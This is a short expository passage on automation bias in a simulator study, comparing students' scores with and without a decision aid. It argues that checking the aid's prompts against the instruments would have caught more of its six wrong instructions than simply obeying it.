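The simulator experiment shows why checking an aid is different from overriding it. Always obeying the aid would have scored 88 out of 100, compared with the 83.7 students scored without it, so ignoring it would have been a mistake. Students who had the aid scored 88.7, hardly better than if they had always obeyed it. If they had glanced at the relevant instrument before obeying each prompt, they could have rejected all six wrong instructions instead of about two. That would have raised their score to about 93, even if they got no better at noticing events for which the aid gave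 no prompt.
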